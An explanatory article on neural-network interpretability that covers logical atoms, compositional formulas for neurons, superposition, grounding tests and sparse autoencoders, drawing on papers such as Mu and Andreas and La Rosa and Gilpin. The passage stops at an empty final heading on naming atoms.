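# Explaining neural networks through human-readable logical atoms

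## What does it mean to explain a neural network in logical atoms?

Neural networks store what they learn from examples as long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. Interpretability researchers try to work out how those numbers turn an input into an output. Some look for logical atoms, which are small statements about the input, such as "contains water" or "the sentence mentions a man", that match something inside the network. They then describe the network's behaviour as a combination of these atoms. If the description is right, a person who knows which atoms hold for an input can follow the network's decision on it and predict decisions on new inputs.

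### Layers, representations and neurons

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights set in training, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A scene classifier, for example, is a network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each kind of place it was trained to recognize, such as "beach". Its first layer takes in pixel values, and its last layer produces the scores. Each layer in between computes a list of numbers called the photograph's *representation* at that layer. Much of the theory treats a representation of 512 numbers, for instance, as a point in a 512-dimensional space.

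A *neuron* is one coordinate of a representation. In an image network, each neuron is a channel that computes a value at every position of a grid laid over the picture, so its response is a map of where in the picture it is active. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined a scene classifier with 512 of these neurons in its final convolutional layer. In a language model, the word usually means a unit inside the MLP block, the part of each layer that processes every position of the text separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use it this way, for a single hidden unit whose output is one number.

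### Why single neurons are hard to read

The easiest network to explain would have one neuron for water, another for sand, and so on. Some neurons come close to this. Others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things people regard as unrelated. The best-known case is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata revisits it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Mu and Andreas manually inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons in their scene classifier and judged 31% of them polysemantic.

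The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than its representation has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example where this works. A representation has two neurons, drawn as the two axes of a sheet of paper, and stores three features: water, sand and sky. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. A photograph that contains only water is the point at the tip of the water arrow. To read the features back, a later layer measures how far the point lies along each arrow and applies a ReLU. The measurement is 1 for water and −1/2 for both sand and sky. The ReLU keeps the 1 and turns each −1/2 into 0, so the layer recovers all three values exactly.

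Features interfere with one another when they occur together. If water and sand are both present, the decoder recovers each at half strength. If all three features are present, as in a photograph of a beach, the arrows cancel, the point returns to the centre, and no decoder can distinguish the photograph from an empty one. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. It also makes the neurons harder for a human to interpret, because each axis picks up at least two of the three arrows however they are rotated.

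Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles to each other are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there is room for both features without overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and cites evidence that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

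Researchers also disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are in current language models. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function. Cammarata attributes much of the older evidence for polysemantic neurons to flawed architectures and weak tools. Tigges and colleagues, at the same company, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model's expert blocks, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed only about a hundred neurons to control a model's choice of verb on a test of subject-verb agreement. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,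 Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them, and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons activates for two inputs that look unrelated, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

Even when a network's neurons are readable, the explanation can be long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons each had to keep. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, but the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rises about twentyfold. Cammarata also acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts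 as "one thing". Much of the dispute depends on those two choices, and anyone translating a network's numbers into logical statements has to make both.

### Concepts, logical atoms and formulas

Mu and Andreas define a *concept* as a function that returns 1 if an input has a certain property and 0 if it does not. The input can be a whole photograph, a sentence or a single pixel. For the concept "water", the function returns 1 on every pixel in a region people have labelled as water. A concept in this sense amounts to the set of inputs on which the function returns 1.

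A *logical atom* is the statement that a particular input has a certain human-readable property. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the smallest unit of explanation. One of the paper's examples, from a system that classifies reviews, is "awesome ≥ 2", which is true of a review that contains the word "awesome" at least twice. An atom doesn't have to refer to something the network receives as input. It may refer to whole words when the network processes fragments of words, or to a grammatical category that a separate program assigns.

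Joining atoms with AND, OR and NOT gives a *formula*. Mu and Andreas searched for formulas that describe single neurons. For neuron 483 of their scene classifier, they found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". On a patch of grey sea, "water" is true and "blue" is false, so the formula is true and the neuron should be active. The neuron should be inactive on bright blue sea, where "blue" is also true.

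A formula can explain a network only if its words are connected to the network. This connection, called *grounding*, links an internal unit to something a person can recognise in the input. For neuron 483, it is the measured overlap between the image regions where the neuron is strongly active and the regions where the formula holds according to human labels. The overlap is far from complete for most neurons, so a grounded formula is an approximation, and its quality has to be reported with it.

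### The two meanings of "atom"

The literature also uses "atom" for something that is neither true nor false. In sparse coding, a technique from signal processing, one describes each signal as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary, and the elements go by the name of atoms. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, apply this to networks. They write a representation m as

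m = δ₁d₁ + δ₂d₂ + δ₃d₃ + …

where at most K of the coefficients δ differ from zero. Each d is a *dictionary atom*: a direction in the representation space, with a coefficient that gives its strength. Many researchers call it a feature.

Turning a dictionary atom into a logical atom takes a threshold and a name. Suppose the representation of a beach photograph is 4.0·d₁₇ + 1.1·d₅₂ + 0.2·d₉₀. With a threshold of 0.5, directions 17 and 52 are present and direction 90 is absent, which gives each of them a truth value. Someone then looks through the photographs in which direction 17 is strong, sees wet sand in all of them, and names it "contains wet sand". This gives a statement that is true or false of any photograph, and a place in the network to check it.

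Each of these steps loses something. The threshold treats strengths of 0.6 and 4.0 as the same fact. The name may fit only the strongest cases, because people tend to look at those. Neurons must also be thresholded and named. Mu and Andreas count a neuron in the scene classifier as active wherever its value is in the top 0.5% of its values across the dataset, while for a language network they use any value above zero. A different threshold can select different inputs and so lead to a different name.

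Hu and colleagues use "atom" only for directions that remain distinguishable when they occur together. Their criterion extends a classical one: if up to K directions are active at once, the overlap between any two must stay below 1/(2K − 1). In the example of the three arrows, the overlap has size 1/2. With one feature active at a time, the limit is 1 and the arrows pass the classical test, but with two it drops to 1/3 and they fail. Passing ensures that a direction can be told apart from the others, but Hu and colleagues leave it to experiment to determine whether the direction corresponds to anything a person would name.

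### Where the atoms come from

Some methods start from a fixed list of labelled concepts. For the scene classifier, Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts and colours, with labels for individual pixels. Such a method might explain "beach" by pointing to one neuron that fits "water" and another that fits "sand". The concepts have clear names, but explanations can only use concepts on the list. For example, the method gave one neuron the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

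A second approach trains the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts "water", "sand" and "sky", then predicts "beach" from those predictions alone. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) writes this structure generally as f(x) = q(p(x)), where p maps the input to concepts and q produces the answer using only those concepts, although the CME method looks for such a split in a network that already exists. Lee and colleagues restrict their rules in a similar way, because a model that still has access to the raw input may "cheat" by predicting from it directly and attaching an explanation that played no part in the prediction.

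The remaining option is to discover the atoms in the network. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild representations from a few active directions, can do this without a list of concepts. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In the scene classifier, a direction found this way might respond to the line of foam where waves run out on sand, a concept people would be unlikely to put on a list. The autoencoder doesn't name the directions it finds, so someone has to name them afterwards.

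### How the atoms combine

Whatever their source, the atoms must be combined to explain a decision. One way to combine them is a Boolean formula. For example, the classifier answers "beach" when "water AND sand AND NOT wall" is true. The reader can check each atom against the photograph, and the formula gives a definite answer for every combination of true and false atoms.

A weighted sum adds up evidence. Suppose water contributes 2 points, sand 3 and an indoor wall −4, and the answer is "beach" when the total exceeds 4. A photograph with water and sand scores 5 and passes. A desert scores 3, and an indoor pool with a strip of sand scores 1. When atoms are simply true or false, this sum gives the same answers as the formula above, but it can also take account of how strongly each atom is present, so that a lot of sand makes up for a thin line of sea. However, no choice of weights and cut-off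 can express "water or sand, but not both", which is easy to write as a formula. Explanations often combine formulas and weighted sums. In the networks that Mu and Andreas studied, a formula describes each neuron, and the weights of the final layer determine how much that neuron adds to each class.

Neither of these records arrangement. A beach photograph turned upside down still contains sand, water and sky, so every atom keeps its truth value. To distinguish the two images, an explanation has to bind sand to the bottom, water to the middle and sky to the top. The need is more obvious in text, where "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog" contain the same words. Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to future work.

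### Four tests of an explanation

An explanation can look convincing but be worthless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which the usual statistics found regions that seemed to respond to pictures of people. Researchers therefore test explanations, and four tests matter most here.

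A researcher can test an explanation method by building data or a network from atoms chosen in advance and checking whether the method recovers them. An ordinary scene classifier has no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers have to judge the method there by how well it does on the constructed cases.

If no wet-sand direction appears in a second run with a different random seed, a larger dictionary or other photographs, the first one may reflect the method more than the network.

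Hu and colleagues tested whether dictionary atoms match human concepts by comparing them with the basic units of meaning in HowNet, a concept database built by experts. A single atom captured the whole unit in only about 1% of cases, and most units needed more than six atoms. By that standard, a concept like "sand" is more likely to be represented by a group of directions than by one.

Shi and colleagues stress that recovering a direction does not establish what the network does with it. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the wet-sand direction from the representation and running the remaining layers as before. If the beach score does not change, the classifier was using other information to recognise that beach, however well the direction tracks wet sand.

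## How is a single neuron described by a logical formula?

The usual procedure extends *Network Dissection* (2017), in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues matched each neuron of an image network with the single concept that fitted it best. The concepts came from Broden, a collection of images with human labels for objects, parts, materials, colours and other properties. Mu and Andreas kept their way of scoring matches but replaced the single concept with a logical formula.

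### From activations to a formula

The procedure starts with a *probing dataset*, a set of labelled images that can differ from the network's training data. The researcher runs the network on every image and records the neuron's activations. In a late layer these form a coarse grid, which the researcher enlarges to the size of the image by interpolation. A threshold then turns the grid into a *mask*, which is 1 at pixels where the neuron counts as active and 0 elsewhere. The top-0.5% threshold gives every neuron about the same number of active pixels across the dataset, though one neuron's active pixels may all lie in a few images.

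The human labels supply a mask for each concept, and AND, OR and NOT combine these masks pixel by pixel. The score of a formula is its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the neuron:

IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) ÷ (pixels where the neuron is active, the formula is true, or both)

The counts cover the whole dataset. The score ranges from 0, when the two masks share no pixels, to 1, when they coincide. Pixels where the neuron is active but the formula is false lower the score, as do pixels where the formula is true but the neuron is inactive.

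Network Dissection scores each concept individually and does not combine them. Scoring every formula the same way is not feasible, because 1,198 concepts and the connectives AND, OR and AND NOT produce about 15 billion formulas of just three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore use *beam search*. Their program scores all the single concepts and keeps the best ten. It then joins each of these to every concept with every connective, scores the results and keeps the best ten again, repeating this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

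A small example shows how the search works and how it can fail. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives masks for one neuron and three concepts over six image locations. The last three rows of the table combine the concepts.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
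| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| B AND A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C AND NOT A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (C AND NOT A) OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

Concept A covers two of the neuron's three active locations and adds two wrong ones, so it scores 2/5. B also covers two but adds only one wrong location, so it scores 2/4. If the search keeps only the best candidate at each step, it keeps B, tries every way of extending it, and selects "B AND A" because the AND removes the wrong location 4. Only C is left, and every way of adding it lowers the score, to 1/3 with AND or AND NOT and to 3/5 with OR. The search therefore ends at 2/3, with location 3 unexplained.

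The formula "(C AND NOT A) OR B" scores 3/4. C contributes location 3, "AND NOT A" removes C's other locations, and B contributes locations 1 and 2 but also adds one wrong location. The search misses this formula because the intermediate formula, "C AND NOT A", scores only 1/3, which is worse than C alone. With three concepts, a wide enough beam would keep the intermediate formula. With more than a thousand, other formulas can easily take its place.

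### Formulas for a scene classifier and a language network

Mu and Andreas's scene classifier was a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on the Places365 photo collection. The mean IoU of the best formula rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, then levelled off. For example, the best single label for neuron 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, scores 0.17, so the neuron looks more like a detector of sports grounds. Single labels also make different neurons look alike. Fifteen neurons had "pool table" as their best label, and only 42% of labels belonged to just one neuron, compared with 97% of three-concept formulas. Some of the gain in IoU may come from accidents of the dataset, because each formula is scored on the same images used to find it.

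Mu and Andreas manually checked the ten-concept formulas of 128 neurons. They found a meaningful combination of concepts in 88 (69%) and judged the other 40 polysemantic. In 50 of the 88, the words in the formula were related, as in a formula about towers or bathrooms. In 28, the images shared a visual pattern but the words were not obviously related, as with the detector of vertical rails. The other ten were specialised versions of a labelled concept, such as water that is not blue. These are the researchers' own judgements, and whether a neuron counts as polysemantic may depend on the words available to describe it.

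The second network performed natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Mu and Andreas trained it on 570,000 sentence pairs and probed the 1,024 neurons of its last hidden layer with another 10,000 pairs. Each mask covered sentence pairs instead of pixels. The atoms recorded whether one of 2,000 common words, or a part of speech such as a noun, occurred in the premise or in the hypothesis, and how many words the two sentences shared.

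Many of these neurons responded to shallow cues. One was active when "man" occurred in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". Another responded to "nobody" in the hypothesis, and its formula reached an IoU of 0.465. In the dataset, "nobody" and "sleeping" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction, so a network can often get the right answer from them without comparing the two sentences.

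Mu and Andreas then measured how accurate each network was on the inputs that activated a given neuron. Accuracy tended to rise with the neuron's IoU in the scene classifier (a correlation of 0.31) but fall with it in the language network (−0.60). They suggest that labels such as "water" are relevant to recognising a scene, while a rule about a few words is too simple for inference, so a neuron that closely fits such a rule probably depends on an accidental cue.

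Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to create inputs that fool the networks, which they call "copy-paste" examples. They used the final layer's weights to find which neurons support each class, then edited inputs by hand to match those neurons' formulas. One neuron that supports "swimming hole" detects water that is not blue. When they recoloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same mistake. A neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though not consistently in other networks. For the language network, they changed the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer became "neutral", but the network predicted "contradiction".

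Mu and Andreas present these as individual cases and give no success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted object, the igloo example was "quite reliable", but pasting a cradle into a street to produce "fire escape" was less so. If the object was too small, the network usually still predicted the original class. The cases show that a person can use a formula to find an edit that works, but they don't isolate the neuron's effect, because pasting an igloo into a corridor changes the activations of many neurons at once.

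### How much of a neuron the formula captures

An IoU of 0.099 is low. If the neuron's mask and the formula's mask are equally large, they share about 18% of their pixels. Network Dissection counted a neuron as a detector at an IoU of only 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this cut-off surprisingly low and notes that only a small fraction of neurons passed it, even in the network that Bau and colleagues rated most interpretable.

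The threshold partly explains the low scores. A neuron's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels, so a concept that covers 5% of them cannot score more than 0.1, even if every active pixel lies inside it. Two other scores help distinguish the kinds of mismatch. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) proposes detection accuracy, the share of the formula's region that the neuron detects. Activation coverage is the share of the neuron's active region that the formula covers. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports both for a ResNet-18 scene classifier, using human labels and formulas of up to three concepts. At the neurons' strongest activations, detection accuracy averages 14% and activation coverage 18%. The formulas therefore miss most of the active pixels and include many inactive ones, so the size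 of the mask cannot fully explain the low scores.

Beam search might also be missing much better formulas. In their 2026 paper, La Rosa and Gilpin checked this with a search that is certain to find the best one. They assume that a formula uses each concept at most once and adds concepts one at a time, from left to right, with AND, OR or AND NOT. They then write the score as

IoU = I ÷ (n + E)

where n is the number of pixels where the neuron is active, I is the number of those where the formula is true, and E is the number of inactive pixels where the formula is true. Since n is fixed, the program only has to keep track of I and E.

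The program counts pixels with one label separately from pixels with several. For pixels with one label, it can calculate the effect of adding a concept exactly. OR adds all of the new concept's pixels, AND removes every pixel, and AND NOT leaves the formula's pixels unchanged. For pixels with several labels, the effect depends on how the labels overlap, so the program calculates the smallest and largest possible counts. These counts give lower and upper bounds on the IoU of each formula and of any longer formula that starts with it.

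The search extends the most promising formula first. It drops any formula whose highest possible score is below a score that another formula is guaranteed to reach. In the example with six locations, extending "B AND A" with AND or AND NOT can only remove locations, so the result cannot exceed 2/3. If the search has already found a formula that scores 3/4, it can drop all these extensions without scoring them. The upper limit is never below a formula's true score, so the search cannot drop the best formula by mistake.

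In the hardest test, with 1,198 labels that often overlapped, this search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. It calculated the exact IoU of 47 formulas on average, compared with almost 54,000 for beam search. In three standard image networks, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161.

For the ResNet-18 neurons on which the two searches disagreed, exact search raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077. Poor searching is therefore not the main reason for the low scores, though it can change what a reader concludes about a neuron. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it provides no evidence for this. The exact search returned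 "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score without that implication.

A formula is also "best" only for the chosen labels, threshold, maximum length and allowed form. For example, the left-to-right rule excludes "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)".

### Could the match be due to chance?

When the best of a thousand concepts has an IoU of 0.05, it may fit by accident. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with INVERT, a method that uses labels for whole images instead of pixel masks. It still uses beam search to find formulas, but scores them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random image that fits the formula than on a random image that does not. Suppose three images fit, with activations 5, 4 and 1, and two do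 not, with activations 3 and 0. The fitting image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6. A formula unrelated to the neuron would score about 0.5.

The AUC is equivalent to the statistic in the Mann–Whitney U test, a standard test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another. INVERT can therefore compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the formula had no connection with the activations. For one neuron, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels had p-values below 0.005. However, INVERT picks the label as the best of many on the same images, so a low p-value is weaker evidence than it would be for a label chosen in advance, as the test assumes.

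Bykov and colleagues also tested INVERT on neurons with a known meaning. Each output neuron of an image classifier stands for one class, so a correct method should name that class. INVERT did so for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three classifiers, and Network Dissection for 19% to 20%. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because it had to work with rectangles drawn around objects instead of exact outlines. On two networks that label individual pixels, Network Dissection was right about 95% of the time, and INVERT was right 99% of the time on one and 95% on the other.

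A high AUC can also come from a very narrow label, so the user has to choose between a precise label and a broad one. For one neuron, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" scored 0.96 but applied to only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a label that covered at least 1%, the best formula was about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and its AUC was 0.82.

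### What NOT means in a formula

Even a formula that closely matches a neuron's activity does not establish what makes the neuron active, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof. NOT is especially easy to misread. "AND NOT blue" means that excluding the pixels labelled "blue" improves the match. This could be because blue suppresses the neuron or because the neuron does not respond to blue.

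A concept can suppress a neuron. For example, if a neuron has a positive weight on an earlier neuron that detects fur and a negative weight on one that detects snouts, a snout lowers its activation. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the concepts under NOT in a neuron's formula suppress it. For each neuron in the last layer before the output, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a small patch into a random corner of each, and measured the change in activation.

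In VGG19, an image classifier, the mean activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. For neurons with a NOT in their formula, the mean was almost the same with a patch showing the concept under NOT (2.51) as with a random patch (2.53). Patches chosen because they activated the neuron least lowered the mean to 0.94. Suppression is therefore common in this network, but the formulas do not identify the concepts that cause it.

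The experiment doesn't contradict the formulas, because NOT in a formula applies to the same pixel as the other terms. Pasting something blue into a corner doesn't change the water's colour. When Mu and Andreas recoloured the water, the prediction did change, although they did not report the neuron's activation.

Suppression matters in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to classify skin lesions from images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. A standard correction penalised the network for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, but the network could still use the absence of a patch as evidence of a malignant one. When the researchers put patches beside malignant lesions instead, this network recognised only 17% of them. Penalising both uses of the patch raised this to 43%. On images without patches, the network penalised for both uses was 81%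 accurate, the same as one trained without patches.

### Activations below the top 0.5%

A formula for a neuron's top 0.5% of activations does not describe the other 99.5%. Later layers also receive these weaker activations, and the neuron may respond to something else at moderate strength. In their open-vocabulary paper, La Rosa and Gilpin therefore use clustering to divide each neuron's activations into five ranges and search for a separate formula for each.

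With human labels, the mean IoU falls steadily from 0.219 in the lowest range to 0.070 in the highest. The higher scores do not mean that weak activations are easier to understand, because when nothing matches a low range, the search tends to return the same default formula for many neurons, often one involving a common object such as "building". The five formulas cover more of a neuron's behaviour, but readers may learn little about that particular neuron from the ones for weak activations.

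INVERT uses no threshold, because the AUC compares activations at every level. But it gives the neuron one formula for its whole range, so it cannot show that strong and moderate activations have different causes.

### Concepts missing from the list

The other common objection is that the list of concepts is fixed. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron gets a low score if it matches a concept missing from the list. The search can also return a wrong label that happens to fit. For example, INVERT first labelled one neuron "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added images with Chinese and Latin watermarks to the probing dataset, the label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron has one of the largest weights for the class "carton", so the network partly recognises cardboard boxes by the watermarks on the photographs.

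Adding concepts takes a lot of work if people have to label them. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual explanations of neurons, notes that Network Dissection works only with images that have pixel-level labels. La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method replaces the human labellers with a segmentation model, which marks the regions of an image that match any words the user types. The user lists concepts, the model produces their masks, and the search for formulas continues as before. If an explanation looks wrong, the user can add a concept and run the method again. A poor suggestion does not lower the score, because the search ignores a concept that fits less well than those it already has.

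On scene photographs, the automatic masks gave slightly better scores than human labels for the strongest activations (0.079 against 0.070), but the formulas from the two sources shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for similar objects. Others are errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

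The benefit was clearer for a network that identifies bird species, for which La Rosa and Gilpin had no suitable human labels. Probing it with labelled scenes produced unrelated concepts such as "pool table". Using a list of bird species, parts and colours instead raised the mean IoU for the strongest activations from 0.052 to 0.077. In a study with 100 participants, the new explanations averaged 4.30 out of 5 for relevance to the task, and the scene-based ones averaged 1.51. These ratings measure how sensible the explanations look to people, not whether the network uses the concepts.

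*Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues) uses a much larger vocabulary, a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. Its method, *concept induction*, collects the images that activate a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activate it to at most 20%. A logic program then uses the objects labelled in each image, and the hierarchy above them, to find a class or combination of classes that includes the first group and excludes the second. The user can trace the reasoning steps behind each neuron's label.

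With such a large vocabulary, it is easy to find a label that separates the two groups by chance. Dalal and colleagues therefore tested each label on new images from a web search, using a scene classifier with a 64-neuron layer. For one neuron, the label "paper towels, jar" had separated the original images with 99.9% accuracy, but none of the 87 new images of paper towels and jars activated it. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of its new images activated the neuron, and 20 neurons had labels that passed. On images they had held back, 19 of these 20 neurons responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to other images.

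Many of the confirmed neurons also often respond to images that don't match their labels. The best cases are quite selective. For example, the neuron labelled "cross walk" activated for 91% of images of pedestrian crossings and 29% of other images. For "building", the one label that failed the significance test, the figures were 81% and 73%, so that neuron's activation is almost no evidence that an image contains a building.

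In this network, a group of neurons represents "skyscraper" more precisely than any single neuron in the group. One neuron was active for 99% of skyscraper images but also for 55% of others. When Dalal and colleagues required four skyscraper neurons to be active together, 81% of skyscraper images still met this condition, and only 13% of others did. This is a reason to look for dictionary atoms, which are directions that can combine many neurons.

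## How are atoms found without a list of concepts?

Sparse dictionary learning produces the dictionary atoms introduced earlier. It learns them from a large collection of unlabeled representations, and people or language models name the atoms afterwards.

### Rebuilding a representation from a few directions

The method approximates a representation x as a sum of atoms:

x ≈ b + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

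Each atom aⱼ has length 1, its strength zⱼ is zero or positive, and b is a constant offset. The dictionary usually has several times more atoms than x has coordinates, but almost all the strengths should be zero for any one input. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied dictionaries of up to 131,000 atoms for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, with fewer than 60 atoms active at a time.

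Classical sparse coding finds the strengths by solving a separate optimisation problem for each input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this with one quick calculation, the *encoder*:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

The encoder takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of x for each atom, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The *decoder* is the sum given above, and its output is the rebuilt representation x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together to make this loss small on average:

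loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt representation. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the atoms multiplied by λ, a weight that the researcher chooses. The atoms need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt representation, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every atom.

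The loss does not measure whether atoms are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and that finding the right underlying structure is a separate matter.

### How the penalty can pick the wrong atom

An example with two coordinates shows how the penalty can favor an atom for a concept that is absent. Suppose the dictionary has an atom for water, (1, 0), one for sand, (0, 1), and one for snow, (0.6, 0.8). A photograph contains water at strength 0.6 and sand at strength 0.8, so its representation is the point (0.6, 0.8). Water and sand rebuild this point exactly, with strengths that add up to 1.4. Snow alone also rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of 1.0. The squared error is zero both times, so snow is selected because it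 has the lower penalty, although the photograph contains no snow. How often this happens depends on how often concepts occur together, which researchers can measure only on synthetic data with known contents.

The L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of atoms. With λ = 0.2, rebuilding the point from snow at strength z gives a loss of (1 − z)² + 0.2z. This loss is lowest at z = 0.9, so the SAE gives snow a strength of 0.9 when the exact value is 1.

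Newer versions change how the encoder selects the active atoms. Suppose it first measures how far a point lies along each atom. For a photograph of pure sand, (0, 1), the readings are 0 for water, 1 for sand and 0.8 for snow, because the snow atom points in nearly the same direction as the sand atom. A ReLU encoder can remove the false snow reading by subtracting 0.8 from every reading, but that leaves sand at only 0.2. Multiplying the result by five restores the 1, but sand at strength 0.9 would then come out as 0.5.

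*JumpReLU* learns a cut-off for each atom, sets readings below it to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With a cut-off of 0.85, the snow reading disappears and sand keeps its strength, whether that is 1 or 0.9. *Gated* SAEs have a similar aim but calculate separately whether an atom is active and how strong it is. *TopK* keeps the K largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty, but a simple input gets as many atoms as a complicated one. *BatchTopK* instead fixes the total for a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK rebuilds representations more accurately than TopK, but that its results against JumpReLU were mixed. None of these changes removes the ambiguity in the example. On the point (0.6, 0.8), the cut-off of 0.85 and TopK with K = 1 both return snow.

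### From small models to production models

In 2018, researchers were already using sparse codes to make sentence representations readable. In 2023, two groups applied SAEs to small language models. One of them, at Anthropic, used the 512-neuron layer described earlier. In 2024, OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, and other groups began to release ready-made dictionaries for open models.

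Doubts about the practical value of SAEs grew in March 2025, when an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results for them on practical tasks and announced that it was giving them a lower priority. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar result from 2026, in a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language. One method takes the difference between average representations and adds it to the model's representations. It scored 84.5 when applied to the representations directly and 42.3 when applied to SAE atoms. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. A simpler method may therefore work better when researchers know what they are looking for, while an SAE is more useful for exploring a model without a target in mind.

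A newer alternative uses no dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a system built from two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy turns a representation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the representation from that description.

### How an atom gets its name

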